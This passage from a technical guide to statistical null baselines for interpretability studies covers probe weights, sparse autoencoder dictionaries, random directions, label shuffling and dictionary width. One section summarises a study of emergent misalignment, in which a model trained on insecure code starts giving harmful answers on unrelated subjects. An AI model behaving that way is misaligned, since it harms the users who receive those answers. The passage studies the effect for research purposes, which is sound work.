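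The figures on unused dimensions come from a 2023 replication of Bricken and colleagues' work. Its author trained an SAE on the layer of 2,048 neurons and also measured how concentrated each learned feature is in a few neurons, using the share of its squared decoder weights on the top neuron and the share on the next nine. This measurement excluded features that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, about 60% of the total.

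The author called a feature dense if its top ten neurons held less than 35% of the squared weight, and 92.1% of the features were dense. Another 3.9% depended mainly on a single neuron, with more than 35% of the squared weight on the top neuron and less than 10% on the next nine. The remaining 4.0% were spread over roughly ten neurons.

The replication gave no random baseline for these shares. The formula supplies one:

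| Part of the squared weight | Share for a random direction | Cut-off in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Top neuron | 0.7% | More than 35% for a single-neuron feature |
| Next nine neurons | 4.1% | Less than 10% for a single-neuron feature |
| Top ten neurons | 4.8% | Less than 35% for a dense feature |

Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the features that depend on a single neuron. A random direction in this layer has a probability of less than one in 10¹⁸⁰ of having 35% of its squared length on any one neuron.

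The baseline matters more for the dense features. Random directions in this layer rarely have a top-ten share above 6%, so we would easily reject the isotropic null for a feature with a 30% share, even though it would still count as dense. We would need the individual shares to know how many of the 92.1% are at chance level.

The replication did include a random baseline for another measure, kurtosis. Almost every feature had a higher kurtosis than normally distributed random numbers, which suggests that few features spread their weights as evenly as a random direction does. For weights that average zero, kurtosis is their average fourth power divided by the square of their average square, which equals d divided by the participation ratio. A random direction has a kurtosis of about 3, which corresponds to a participation ratio of 683 in this layer. The highest values among the features were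 around 1,700, which corresponds to a participation ratio of about 1.2.

Nearly all the features favour individual neurons more than a random direction would, but most still have at least 65% of their squared weight outside their top ten neurons. The author could not rule out that training had added noise to features that are really sparser. Such noise would lower the top neurons' measured shares, because a random component spreads its weight across the whole layer.

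### Probe directions in a puzzle-solving network

Rodrigues and Kang also used random directions to judge how similar their classifiers were to one another. Their network keeps an internal state of 512 numbers for each square of a Sudoku grid and updates it repeatedly. They trained classifiers on these states for four properties: whether the digit in a square breaks the row rule, the column rule or the box rule, and whether it is correct.

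Two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.035, as the formula √(2/π)/√d predicts. At the network's final step, the three rule-breaking probes had an average similarity of 0.95 with one another, and the correctness probe had a similarity of −0.33 with them. These similarities are much larger in magnitude than chance would produce. Some of this may come from the labels, since a misplaced digit often breaks more than one rule.

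Their second statistic shows the same selection effect as the top-k share. They subtracted the average of the four Sudoku probe directions from each one and measured how much of the remaining variation lies along the single best axis. Four centred vectors span only three dimensions, so an even split would put 33.3% on each axis. The random baseline was higher, at 35.9%, because the best axis is chosen after seeing the vectors. The observed value was 95.4%. For nine probes on a maze task, an even split would be 12.5%, the baseline was 14.9%, and the observed value was 24.5%.

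The maze probes also show that a single weight direction may mean little. One probe recognised dead ends with 83.5% accuracy, but the directions learned in five training runs with different random seeds had an average similarity of only 0.02, no more than random directions would have. Testing any one of these directions for concentration would describe that training run rather than the property. It is therefore worth retraining the classifier several times before the test to check that w stays roughly the same.

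Even the well-aligned Sudoku probes are weak evidence that the network uses the probe directions, because removing them from its state changed its answers about as little as removing random directions did.

### An effective dimension of ten billion

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) applies the random-direction null to a model's weights instead of its activations. Emergent misalignment is the finding that a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf tested whether the first step of such training already pushes Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct towards harmful answers in general. For each of 195 test prompts, he computed the direction in weight space that most increases the model's preference for a harmful answer over a harmless one, then measured its cosine similarity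 with the first training step.

In a space with so many dimensions, even related directions have small cosine similarities, so the values are hard to interpret without a baseline. Nadaf used a vector of random signs as the baseline, which is acceptable here because he compared it with other vectors and did not look for its largest entries. The standard deviation of its cosine similarities should be 1/√n, where n is the number of weights. The measured standard deviation of 8.56 × 10⁻⁶ gives an effective dimension of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰, which agrees with the number of weights in training.

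The standard deviation of the alignments is a quick check on any implementation of the null. If it isn't about 0.0167 for random directions in a layer of 3,584 units, there is an error in the code or in the way it draws the directions.

Nadaf's results also show the limits of testing a single random vector. Its average cosine similarity was 2.86 × 10⁻⁶, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, although the true average over all random vectors is exactly zero. The interval reflects variation between prompts for that one vector. The prompts probably share part of their direction in weight space, so a vector that happens to point slightly towards one of them points slightly towards many. Drawing more vectors would fix this, but testing more prompts would not.

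Every training step on real text exceeded the null by a huge margin:

| First training step on | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.019 |
| The same code, presented as teaching material | 0.018 |
| Ordinary, harmless chat | 0.024 |
| Insecure code with prompts and answers mismatched | 0.032 |
| Random signs | 0.000003 |

Training on insecure code scored more than 2,000 standard deviations above the random vector, but training on harmless chat scored even higher. Rejecting this null therefore shows only that the direction came from real text. To isolate the effect of bad intent, Nadaf compared the insecure code with its teaching version on the same prompts and found a difference of 0.0014.

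The same caution applies to his main geometric result. For each of four subjects, including medicine and code, he extracted four directions in the model's activations that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one. The sets for two different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, where 1 would mean that they span the same space. Random sets would overlap by 4/5,120, or 0.00078, on average, so the observed value is 657 times larger. This even-share baseline is appropriate because neither set was chosen to match the other. But directions for writing style, such as formal against casual, overlapped by 0.801 across the same subjects, over 1,000 times the baseline. The large ratio is due as much to the size of the space as to anything special about the speaker's character.

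### What a rejection means

Rejecting the isotropic null means that w is more closely aligned with the chosen basis than a random direction is, but k features may still not be enough to explain the classifier.

Suppose two classifiers on 3,584 units have top-ten shares of 4% and 40%. With 999 draws, the second will have p = 0.001, and the first usually will too. But in the first classifier, 96% of the squared weight lies outside the top ten, and a model restricted to those ten units may well fail. The two classifiers differ in their excess over the null (the observed share minus the average share of the random draws), which is 1 percentage point for the first and 37 for the second. A report should give the observed share, the null average, the excess, and p with the number of draws, for example "top-10 share 40.0%, random directions 3.0%, excess 37.0 points, p = 0.001 with 999 draws".

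A ratio or a number of standard deviations is a poor substitute for the excess, because both depend on the size and spread of the null distribution, which are very small in a wide layer. Nadaf avoided using standardised effect sizes as a criterion because a difference of a few percent can look very large when the statistic barely varies under the null.

Rejecting the null does not explain why w favours the basis. A penalty that pushes weights to zero will cause a rejection, and a few units with unusual variances may cause one too. The possible effect of unusual variances is the main objection to drawing directions uniformly.

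A failure to reject the null also applies only to the basis tested. For example, a classifier whose weight is spread thinly over 2,048 neurons could look much like a random direction in the neuron basis, even if it points exactly along a single feature in the SAE's dictionary.

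## Nulls that keep more of the data's structure

The isotropic null is easy to reject because real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and training can turn that unevenness into uneven weights regardless of the labels. Suppose ten of a layer's 3,584 units have a standard deviation ten times that of the rest, and a researcher builds a classifier by subtracting one class's average activation from the other's. Even if the labels are random, the top ten units will hold about 21% of the squared weight on average, compared with 3.0% for an isotropic direction. A classifier with a top-ten share of 15% would get p = 0.001 against the isotropic null, even though its weight is less concentrated than that of a typical classifier trained on random labels.

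A stronger null keeps the structure that produces concentration by itself and removes only the part that the claim is about.

### Directions with the data's covariance

The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of every unit and the covariance of every pair of units. To draw a covariance-matched direction, you can factor Σ into a matrix L times its transpose, multiply L by a standard Gaussian vector, and divide the result by its length. You can also draw one without computing Σ by subtracting the mean activation from every example, multiplying each centered example by its own standard normal number, and dividing the sum by its length. The rest of the test is the same as for isotropic directions.

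Random mixtures of activations keep the units' variances and correlations. They lose any link to the labels and any structure that variances and correlations don't capture, such as clusters of similar activations. Rejecting this null shows that w is more concentrated than a random mixture would be.

This null changed how researchers interpreted a result about SAEs. In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction changes the model's next-word predictions far more than moving the activation the same distance in an isotropic random direction. Researchers interpreted this as a pathology of SAE errors. In a forum report, Daniel (2024) repeated the comparison with a "cov-random mixture", the difference between two random vectors that share the mean and covariance of real activations. The subtraction cancels the mean, so after rescaling the mixture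 has the same distribution as the directions built from L.

Moving along the mixtures changed the predictions about as much as the SAE reconstructions did. At layer 6 the two effects were nearly equal for most SAEs. At other layers the SAE's effect was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller, and Daniel could not explain why. Much of the apparent pathology was therefore due to the baseline, since isotropic perturbations have little effect on the model. SAE feature directions also had more effect than isotropic ones, but whether they had more effect than the mixtures depended on the type of SAE and on how many features could be active at once.

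A covariance-matched null can still contain a mistake. Heimersheim had earlier found that moving an activation towards another real activation changed the output more than moving it towards a random one. Both kinds of direction included the original activation with a minus sign, so moving along them partly erased it. When Daniel removed that component from both, the gap almost vanished.

### Retraining on shuffled labels

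Covariance-matched directions suit only one kind of classifier, because other training methods respond to variance differently. The shuffled-label null avoids this problem by repeatedly reassigning the class labels at random, retraining the classifier and measuring its concentration. This keeps the activations, class sizes and training method the same and removes only the link between activations and labels.

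We can work out the weights that label shuffling produces for three common methods. Let X be the table of n examples by d units, with each unit's mean subtracted, so that Σ = XᵀX/n. Let y be a list of n random labels, half +1 and half −1. The weights average to zero over many shuffles, so their covariance describes the shape of their distribution. Random labels are almost uncorrelated with one another, so yyᵀ averages to roughly the identity matrix and drops out of the calculation.

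- Difference of means has weights (2/n)Xᵀy, with covariance (4/n²)XᵀX = (4/n)Σ.
- Least squares has weights (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, with covariance (XᵀX)⁻¹ = (1/n)Σ⁻¹.
- Ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty λ, has weights (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy, with covariance (1/n)(Σ + λI)⁻¹Σ(Σ + λI)⁻¹.

The variance of the weights along a principal axis is therefore proportional to s for difference of means, 1/s for least squares and s/(s + λ)² for ridge, where s is the variance of the data along that axis. The table shows how noise weights would spread over three axes with λ = 10.

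| Variance of the data along the axis | Difference of means | Ridge, λ = 10 | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 20% | 1% |
| 10 | 9% | 60% | 9% |
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 90% |

Ridge puts most weight on axes whose variance is close to λ. Ridge approaches least squares as λ shrinks and difference of means as λ grows.

Covariance-matched directions therefore have the wrong shape for testing a least-squares classifier. In the layer with ten high-variance units, least squares fitted to noise labels would give those units very little weight, and the top-ten share would be about 3%. A least-squares classifier with a share of 15% would be strongly concentrated, but a test against the covariance-matched null, which averages 21%, would not detect this. Retraining on noise labels gives the right shape without a formula, so it also works for logistic regression, whose weights have no closed form.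 With many more examples than units and no penalty, logistic regression weights trained on noise labels have nearly the least-squares shape.

The retraining has to repeat every step that used the labels, including the choice of penalty, layer and features. An L1 penalty that leaves 30 nonzero weights with the real labels may leave none with shuffled labels, which makes the top-k share undefined. One solution is to relax the penalty in each shuffle until the same number of nonzero weights remain.

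Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, measured how leaving out the retraining affects false alarms. To detect whether a language model was trained on a benchmark's questions, Braun used a probe that separates those questions from comparable unseen ones. In simulations with no such contamination, resampling the questions while keeping the trained probe fixed gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for shuffling the labels and refitting the probe.

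The same rule applies to a baseline that the researcher estimates and subtracts. On real models, Braun subtracted an estimated baseline and held it fixed during the shuffles. Estimates from different random splits of the data had a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. Including this variation raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

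Shuffling also assumes that, if there were no signal, any example could equally well have had either label. Groups of related examples break this assumption. If a dataset contains 100 versions of each statement, the researcher should shuffle labels between statements and give all versions of a statement the same label, because shuffling the label of each version separately makes the null distribution too narrow.

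Rejecting the null shows that the real labels produce more concentration than noise does, but not that the property is unusual, because classifiers for most real properties may be just as concentrated.

### Classifiers trained for other concepts

Suppose a truth classifier has a top-ten share of 30% and retraining it on shuffled labels gives 5%. If classifiers for sentiment, language and verb tense on the same layer also have shares near 30%, then this much concentration in ten units is typical of classifiers on that layer and is little evidence of anything specific to truth.

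This null ranks the classifier of interest among classifiers of the same kind, each trained on a labelled dataset for a different, unrelated property. It keeps everything about how the layer represents real properties and changes only which property is classified. The smallest possible p-value is 0.05 with 19 properties and about 0.009 with 113, the number of datasets in Kantamneni and colleagues' collection. Because the properties are not a random sample of all properties, the p-value is only a rank within the collection.

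The datasets must be of similar size, because a smaller dataset gives noisier weights, and noise spreads the weight over more units. Suppose the means of two classes differ by 1 on each of ten units and not at all on the other 3,574, and every unit has variance 1 within each class. A difference-of-means classifier then has a top-ten share of about 87% when trained on 10,000 examples and about 41% when trained on 1,000, although the property and the layer are the same. Class balance and label quality have similar effects.

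Nadaf's comparison between character directions and writing-style directions was an informal version of this null, and it showed that a large overlap was not unique to character. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, applied a version of it to interventions. They suppressed three features of Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct linked to its philosophical style of answering. The model then sometimes filled its sentences with meaningless placeholders when asked for a recipe or help with a flat tyre.

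As a control, they suppressed five other sets of three features by the same amount. They drew these from 71 features that were active on ordinary instructions but unrelated to the philosophical style. Placeholders appeared in 7 of 72 completions with the chosen features and in none of 360 with the control sets. But the chosen features did not cause more damage overall, as measured by a standard detector of broken text. It flagged 4% of their completions, compared with 8% to 54% for the control sets.

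### Random dictionaries of the same size

A claim about SAE features also depends on the dictionary. To test whether the learned directions matter, one can replace all M of them with random directions, either isotropic or covariance-matched, and repeat the whole analysis. This null keeps the number of features and dimensions but removes whatever the SAE learned about feature directions.

Substituting a random dictionary is simple for alignments and pursuit, which use only the directions. Tests of prediction or use also need feature activations, so a fair random dictionary needs an encoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with one part kept at or near its random starting values. Their main tests used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and dictionaries of 73,728 features. In one version, the decoder directions stayed fixed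 and the rest of the SAE learned to use them. In a looser version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In a third, the encoder directions stayed fixed.

They compared these with a fully trained SAE on several tests. Sparse probing trains a classifier on one feature per concept, chosen the way Kantamneni and colleagues chose their 16 or 128. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. The table gives averages over three training runs, with about 160 features active per token.

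| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder fixed, covariance-matched | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also measured interpretability by having one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the version kept near its random start scored 0.87 (0.88 in the body of the paper).

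Korznikov and colleagues concluded that their baselines match trained SAEs and that current tests cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features. Their sparse probing result is hard to dismiss, because a concept classifier that reaches 0.70 using one feature out of 73,728 is no evidence for the learned dictionary if a classifier using a random dictionary reaches 0.69.

The broader conclusion is less secure. The headline scores come from different baselines: the fixed decoder scored 0.69 on probing, while the looser version scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on editing. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything, and the fixed decoder did much worse on editing. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

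The looser version also leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to that point. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature. Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

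Matching the covariance helped the random decoder but hurt the random encoder. With a fixed decoder, covariance-matched directions explained 57% of the variance and isotropic ones 43%. With a fixed encoder, the figures were 11% and 48%. A plausible reason is that covariance-matched encoder directions nearly all respond to the same few high-variance axes, so the features duplicate one another. A researcher should try both kinds and compare the SAE with whichever explains more variance.

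Rejecting this null shows that the learned directions do better than chance directions on the test used, but they may still not be the network's own features. In an experiment on artificial data with 3,200 known features, Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent.

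### Matching the number of features

A comparison between dictionaries also has to hold the number of features fixed, because a classifier with more features usually predicts better. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) compared three sets of features from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: a 65,536-feature SAE, a random dictionary of the same size, and the layer's 4,096 units. The task was to predict from a clinical trial's protocol whether the trial would finish or stop early.

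The matching took three steps:

1. Keep the same fraction of features on every token. This meant the 24 largest activations for the SAE and the random dictionary, and the 2 largest for the units.
2. Train an L1-penalised classifier on the SAE features and count the surviving weights. There were 162.
3. For each of the other sets, relax the penalty until at least 162 features survive, keep the 162 with the largest weights and retrain on those.

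Only 96 of the units were active in a usable share of the protocols (1–50%), so they could not reach 162. The classifier built on them used 92, and a report should state such a shortfall.

| Features | Number used | Balanced accuracy | Descriptions that passed a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 162 | 64.8% | 46% |
| Random dictionary | 162 | 62.9% | 20% |
| Units | 92 | 56.9% | 25% |

The SAE was 1.8 points more accurate than the random dictionary, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.9, so the data are compatible with no difference. On a second task, predicting how many people a trial would enrol, the result depended on the number of random features. With 107 features each, the SAE's average error was 363 participants and the random dictionary's was 379, a significant difference. With all 408 random features that survived the penalty, the random dictionary's error was 361.

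The random dictionary still had more candidate features than the SAE (38,115 against 1,520), which favours the random dictionary on accuracy. But the SAE's candidates had already passed a test of whether a language model could describe them, which favours the SAE in the last column. Shen's comparison with expert labels avoids the second problem. For each of 167 attributes that experts had marked in trial criteria, such as pregnancy or allergy, Shen chose the best single feature on half of the trials and scored it on the other half. The SAE detected 58 attributes reasonably well (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.5), the random dictionary 19 and the units 5.

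### Untrained networks

Some structure in activations comes from the input and the architecture, and would be there even if the network had learned nothing. One can measure it by giving a copy of the network random weights, running the same inputs through it, and repeating the analysis on its activations, including training any SAE. This keeps the architecture and the statistics of the text but removes everything the network learned. Rejecting this null shows that training produced the concentration.

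In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random versions. They drew each random weight matrix with the same mean and variance as the trained one, because the size of the weights affects how activations grow from layer to layer. They then trained SAEs on both networks and scored how well a language model could describe the features. The scores of the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random network scored lower in the smallest.

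Heap and colleagues were able to distinguish the trained networks from the random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random networks most features fired on only one or a few tokens at every depth. A feature that fires on only one word is easy to describe, which may be why the trained and random networks had such similar description scores. If the ten features behind a classifier all respond to single words, a random network is the appropriate null.

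Probes must be tuned separately for the untrained network and the trained one. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes to read the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes from an image model, DINOv3. The probes explained 88% of the variance in position for the trained model and 33% for a copy with random weights. Both used the same fixed ridge penalty, which constrains the random network's probes more because its activations vary less. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, the random network's probes explained 66%.

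They also reversed the prediction and measured how much of the activations' variance the positions could explain. The positions explained 18% for the trained model and 2% for the random one, a much larger ratio than in the forward direction. But the reverse measure needs its own baseline. On two standard sets of artificial images, the trained network's activations predicted the hidden variables better than the random network's did, but had a lower reverse score. The random network's activations varied in only a few dimensions on these images, so a few variables could explain much of their variance.

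If a classifier performs no better than chance on the untrained network, its weights are fitted to noise, and this null gives roughly the same result as shuffling the labels.

### Searching many features or several values of k

All these nulls assume that the researcher computes one number. If she reports the strongest of thousands of features or the most striking of several values of k, the null has to make the same search. The maximum-statistic correction does this:

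1. Compute the statistic for every feature on the real labels and keep the largest.
2. Shuffle the labels, recompute the statistic for every feature, and again keep only the largest.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, and compare the observed maximum with the collection of null maxima, using the same p-value formula as for random directions.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used this method to look for features linked to Qwen's philosophical style, among about 32,000. For each feature, they measured the difference in average activation between philosophical answers and answers to practical questions. The largest difference was 31.55. In 200 shuffles the largest difference averaged 1.43, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 3.34, and none reached 31.55, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005. Correcting a separate p-value for each feature would have taken about 640,000 shuffles to reach significance at the 5% level.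 Any other feature whose difference exceeds 95% of the null maxima is also significant after correction.

They had originally ranked features by z-score, dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the differences across all features. They dropped z-scores for the permutation test because shuffling shrinks the standard deviation as well as the differences, so shuffled labels can give a higher z-score than the real ones. For example, if the real labels give a largest difference of 30 and a standard deviation of 1, the z-score is 30. If a shuffle gives a largest difference of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the z-score is 47.

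Raw differences have the opposite weakness, because features with large activations dominate the maximum. It is safer to divide each feature's difference by that feature's standard deviation across all examples, which shuffling doesn't change.

The p-value of 0.005 is still weak evidence about philosophical style. The two groups of answers came from different prompts, with up to 100 answers per prompt, and the test shuffled answers individually. Any difference in subject between the prompts would therefore also produce a low p-value.

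Top-k shares at different values of k can't be compared directly, since a share of 10% is high for k = 10 and low for k = 100. Instead, the researcher can rank the observed share among the null shares at each k, which gives one p-value per k, and keep the smallest. She then does the same for each of the B null draws, treating it as the observed one. The final p-value is the fraction of all B + 1 cases, including the observed one, whose smallest p-value is at least as small as the observed case's. If she tried ten values of k and the smallest p-value was 0.01, the corrected value lies between about 0.01 and 0.10, and it is closer to 0.01 when the shares at different k rise and fall together.

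### Choosing a null

| Question | Null | What a rejection leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does w favour these axes over arbitrary ones? | Isotropic directions | A few units may simply vary more |
| Is a difference-of-means classifier more concentrated than the data's variances and correlations imply? | Covariance-matched directions | Clusters or rare features may cause it, whatever the labels |
| Do the labels produce the concentration? | Retraining on shuffled labels | Most real properties may be as concentrated |
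| Is this property more concentrated than others? | Classifiers for unrelated concepts | The collection of concepts may be unrepresentative |
| Do the learned feature directions matter? | Random or frozen dictionary with the same number of features | They may reflect the input text, not the network's computation |
| Did the network's training produce the result? | Same analysis on an untrained network | The network may not use the features |
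| Is the best of many features or values of k better than chance? | The maximum over the same search, under whichever null fits the claim | Whatever that null leaves open |

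## How dictionary size changes the result

The chance level of a test on SAE features depends on M, the number of features in the dictionary. A random direction is more likely to have a close match in a larger dictionary, which raises the explained norm expected by chance. A larger dictionary also adds many poor matches to the total, which lowers the top-k share. Repeating a test with a larger dictionary may therefore raise the explained norm and lower the top-k share even though the classifier is the same.

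### Two chance levels that move in opposite directions

Both levels come from the threshold formula for a random direction's top-k share, with the M features replacing the layer's units. As before, z is an alignment multiplied by √d. For M = 16,384, the ten best-aligned features are those with |z| above 3.43, and their z² averages 13.6.

Random features in a wide layer are nearly at right angles, so the part of w that k of them can rebuild is about the sum of their squared alignments:

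chance explained norm ≈ (k/d) × (average z² of the k best).

For ten features and d = 3,584, this is 10/3,584 × 13.6, or 3.8%. The top-k share is the same sum divided by the total over all M features. Each feature adds 1/d to that total on average, so the total is M/d. For M = 16,384, the chance share is 10/16,384 × 13.6, or 0.83%. The table repeats the calculation for wider dictionaries.

| Features (M) | Average z² of the ten best | Chance explained norm | Total squared alignment (M/d) | Chance top-ten share | Largest chance cosine |
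|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 13.6 | 3.8% | 4.6 | 0.83% | 0.069 |
| 131,072 | 17.5 | 4.9% | 37 | 0.13% | 0.077 |
| 1,048,576 | 21.5 | 6.0% | 293 | 0.02% | 0.084 |

Each eightfold increase in M raises the average z² of the ten best features by about 4, which adds about 1.1 points to the explained norm. It also multiplies the total squared alignment by eight, so the ten best features' share of that total falls by a factor of more than six. The explained norms in the table are 0.1 to 0.3 points too high, because features that align with w also overlap slightly with one another.

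The last column matters for claims about a single feature. The largest of M chance cosines is roughly √(2 ln M / d), an approximation 5 or 6% above the averages in the table. By this formula, 64 times as many features raise the largest chance cosine by only about a fifth, but the p-value can still change greatly. If the feature closest to w has a cosine of 0.08, the probability of a chance cosine at least that large is about 3% with 16,384 features and about 80% with a million.

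### Comparing results across widths

Suppose the ten best features rebuild 13% of w's norm in both a dictionary of 16,384 features and one of 1,048,576. The excess over chance is 9.2 points in the smaller dictionary but 7.0 in the larger one. The top-ten share falls from about 2.8% to 0.04%, although both are more than twice the chance level.

Results from dictionaries of different widths can be compared only by how far each exceeds its own dictionary's null. The explained norm of a random direction varies by only about 0.25 points from draw to draw, so a test of a 131,072-feature result against the null for 16,384 features would reject the null for almost every random direction.

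Even the top-k share's excess over the null shrinks as the dictionary size M grows, because the total in the denominator keeps growing. The explained norm is better for comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

### One concept spread over several features

In real dictionaries, the features also change with width. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three: one responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more. They called this pattern "feature splitting" and found that the resulting features point in similar directions.

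A wider dictionary can split a broad feature into narrower siblings, which spreads a classifier's weight over them. Suppose w points exactly along a broad feature of a narrow dictionary, so that feature explains all of w's squared norm. In a wider dictionary, 30 siblings replace it, each with a cosine of 0.5 to the broad feature, and their remaining parts are at right angles to one another. The best sibling then explains 25% of w's squared norm, the best ten explain 77%, and all 30 explain 91%. A researcher who kept k at 1 would conclude that the classifier had become far less concentrated.

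Features can also merge in a larger dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, one for each colour and shape. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square needs one active feature instead of two. A classifier for blue would then need one feature in the small dictionary and three in the large one. Real dictionaries contain similar combinations. A second SAE, trained on the decoder directions of the first, broke a feature for Einstein down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

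The value of k for a wide dictionary should therefore allow for siblings. SAE stitching, which the same researchers used to compare dictionaries, has a matching step that can find them. It connects each feature of the smaller dictionary to every feature of the larger one whose cosine similarity with it exceeds a threshold. The researchers used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope, so each model needs its own threshold. If the ten chosen features of a narrow dictionary connect to 45 features of a wide one, a fair comparison uses k = 45 in the wide dictionary for both the classifier and its null.

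Some features were left without a connection. Adding them to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstructions, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. A classifier for a concept that only the larger dictionary contains would look diffuse in the smaller one and concentrated in the larger one, which is the opposite of the effect of splitting.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting hierarchies of concepts as it learns more features. Splitting is therefore weak evidence about the network itself. For example, a truth classifier spread over 40 narrow features doesn't show that the network lacks a general concept of truth.

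### Which features recur at other widths

If the same features turn up in dictionaries of several sizes, a claim about them depends less on the choice of dictionary. The forum post *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* tests whether features recur in this way, using dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 features trained on a layer of 128 neurons in a small language model. For each feature in a smaller dictionary, the post reports the maximum cosine similarity with any feature in a larger one. These maximum similarities formed two clusters, one near 1 and one near 0.3.

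A cosine of 0.3 would be 18 standard deviations from zero in a layer of 3,584 units, but in 128 dimensions it can be explained by chance, because the average best match between a random direction and 8,192 random features is about 0.33. The researchers found that two random dictionaries produced nearly the same distribution as the low cluster. The gap between the real and random distributions was less than twice the gap between two random draws. Doubling the size of the random dictionary raises the average best match only to about 0.34, but it moved the distribution by much more than the gap between real and random, so even a modest error in dictionary size would have spoiled the comparison.

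The high cluster grew with width, but more slowly than the dictionary did. More than 90% of the features in the 256-feature dictionary had a close match in a larger one, compared with fewer than 25% in the 4,096-feature dictionary. The researchers could not say whether the unmatched features were dead, fit noise, or were meaningful features that the larger dictionary happened to miss.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about larger dictionaries. They assume that a network builds its representations from a fixed set of atomic features, only a few of which are active at a time, and prove that larger dictionaries then recover more of these features, starting with the most common. They tested the theory by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. In the 4,096-feature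 SAEs, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE.

The theory also predicts that splitting is temporary, and some of their examples are consistent with this. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature for the prefix "a" covered between 88% and 100% of the cases in each of the groups "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the broad feature missed most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" cases, which now had their own features. With 131,072 features, a broad feature again covered at least 93% of each group, alongside the narrow features.

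The features for prefixes that begin with "a" also overlapped less in the larger dictionary. The median cosine similarity between two of them was 0.144 with 32,768 features and 0.008 with 131,072. Cosine similarities between random directions in this model's 3,072 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.018, so the overlap was well above chance only in the smaller dictionary. A classifier for the prefix "ap" would therefore tend to align with many of these features in the smaller dictionary and with few in the larger one.

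These dictionaries differed in sparsity as well as width. The SAE with 32,768 features used 64 of them per text, and the SAE with 131,072 used 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed the narrower SAEs as many active features as the widest ones, the dip in the broad feature's coverage disappeared. They suspect that too tight a limit on active features is the main cause of splitting. If so, a test result that changes with width may be changing because of sparsity. Their evidence comes from embeddings, and they leave tests on a language model's intermediate layers to later work.

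### Whether a retrained dictionary has the same features

Dictionaries of the same width also differ from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

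Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different seeds shared 42% of their features with 32,768 features on Pythia 160M, and 30% with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B. That comparison changes both the model and the width, but the overlap also fell with width on Pythia alone. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the features in an average SAE appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear descriptions that predicted well when they would fire, so a clear description does not show that a feature will reappear when the SAE is retrained.

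Chance cannot explain matches at this threshold. Even in a layer of 768 units, the best of 16,384 random directions typically reaches a cosine of only about 0.14.

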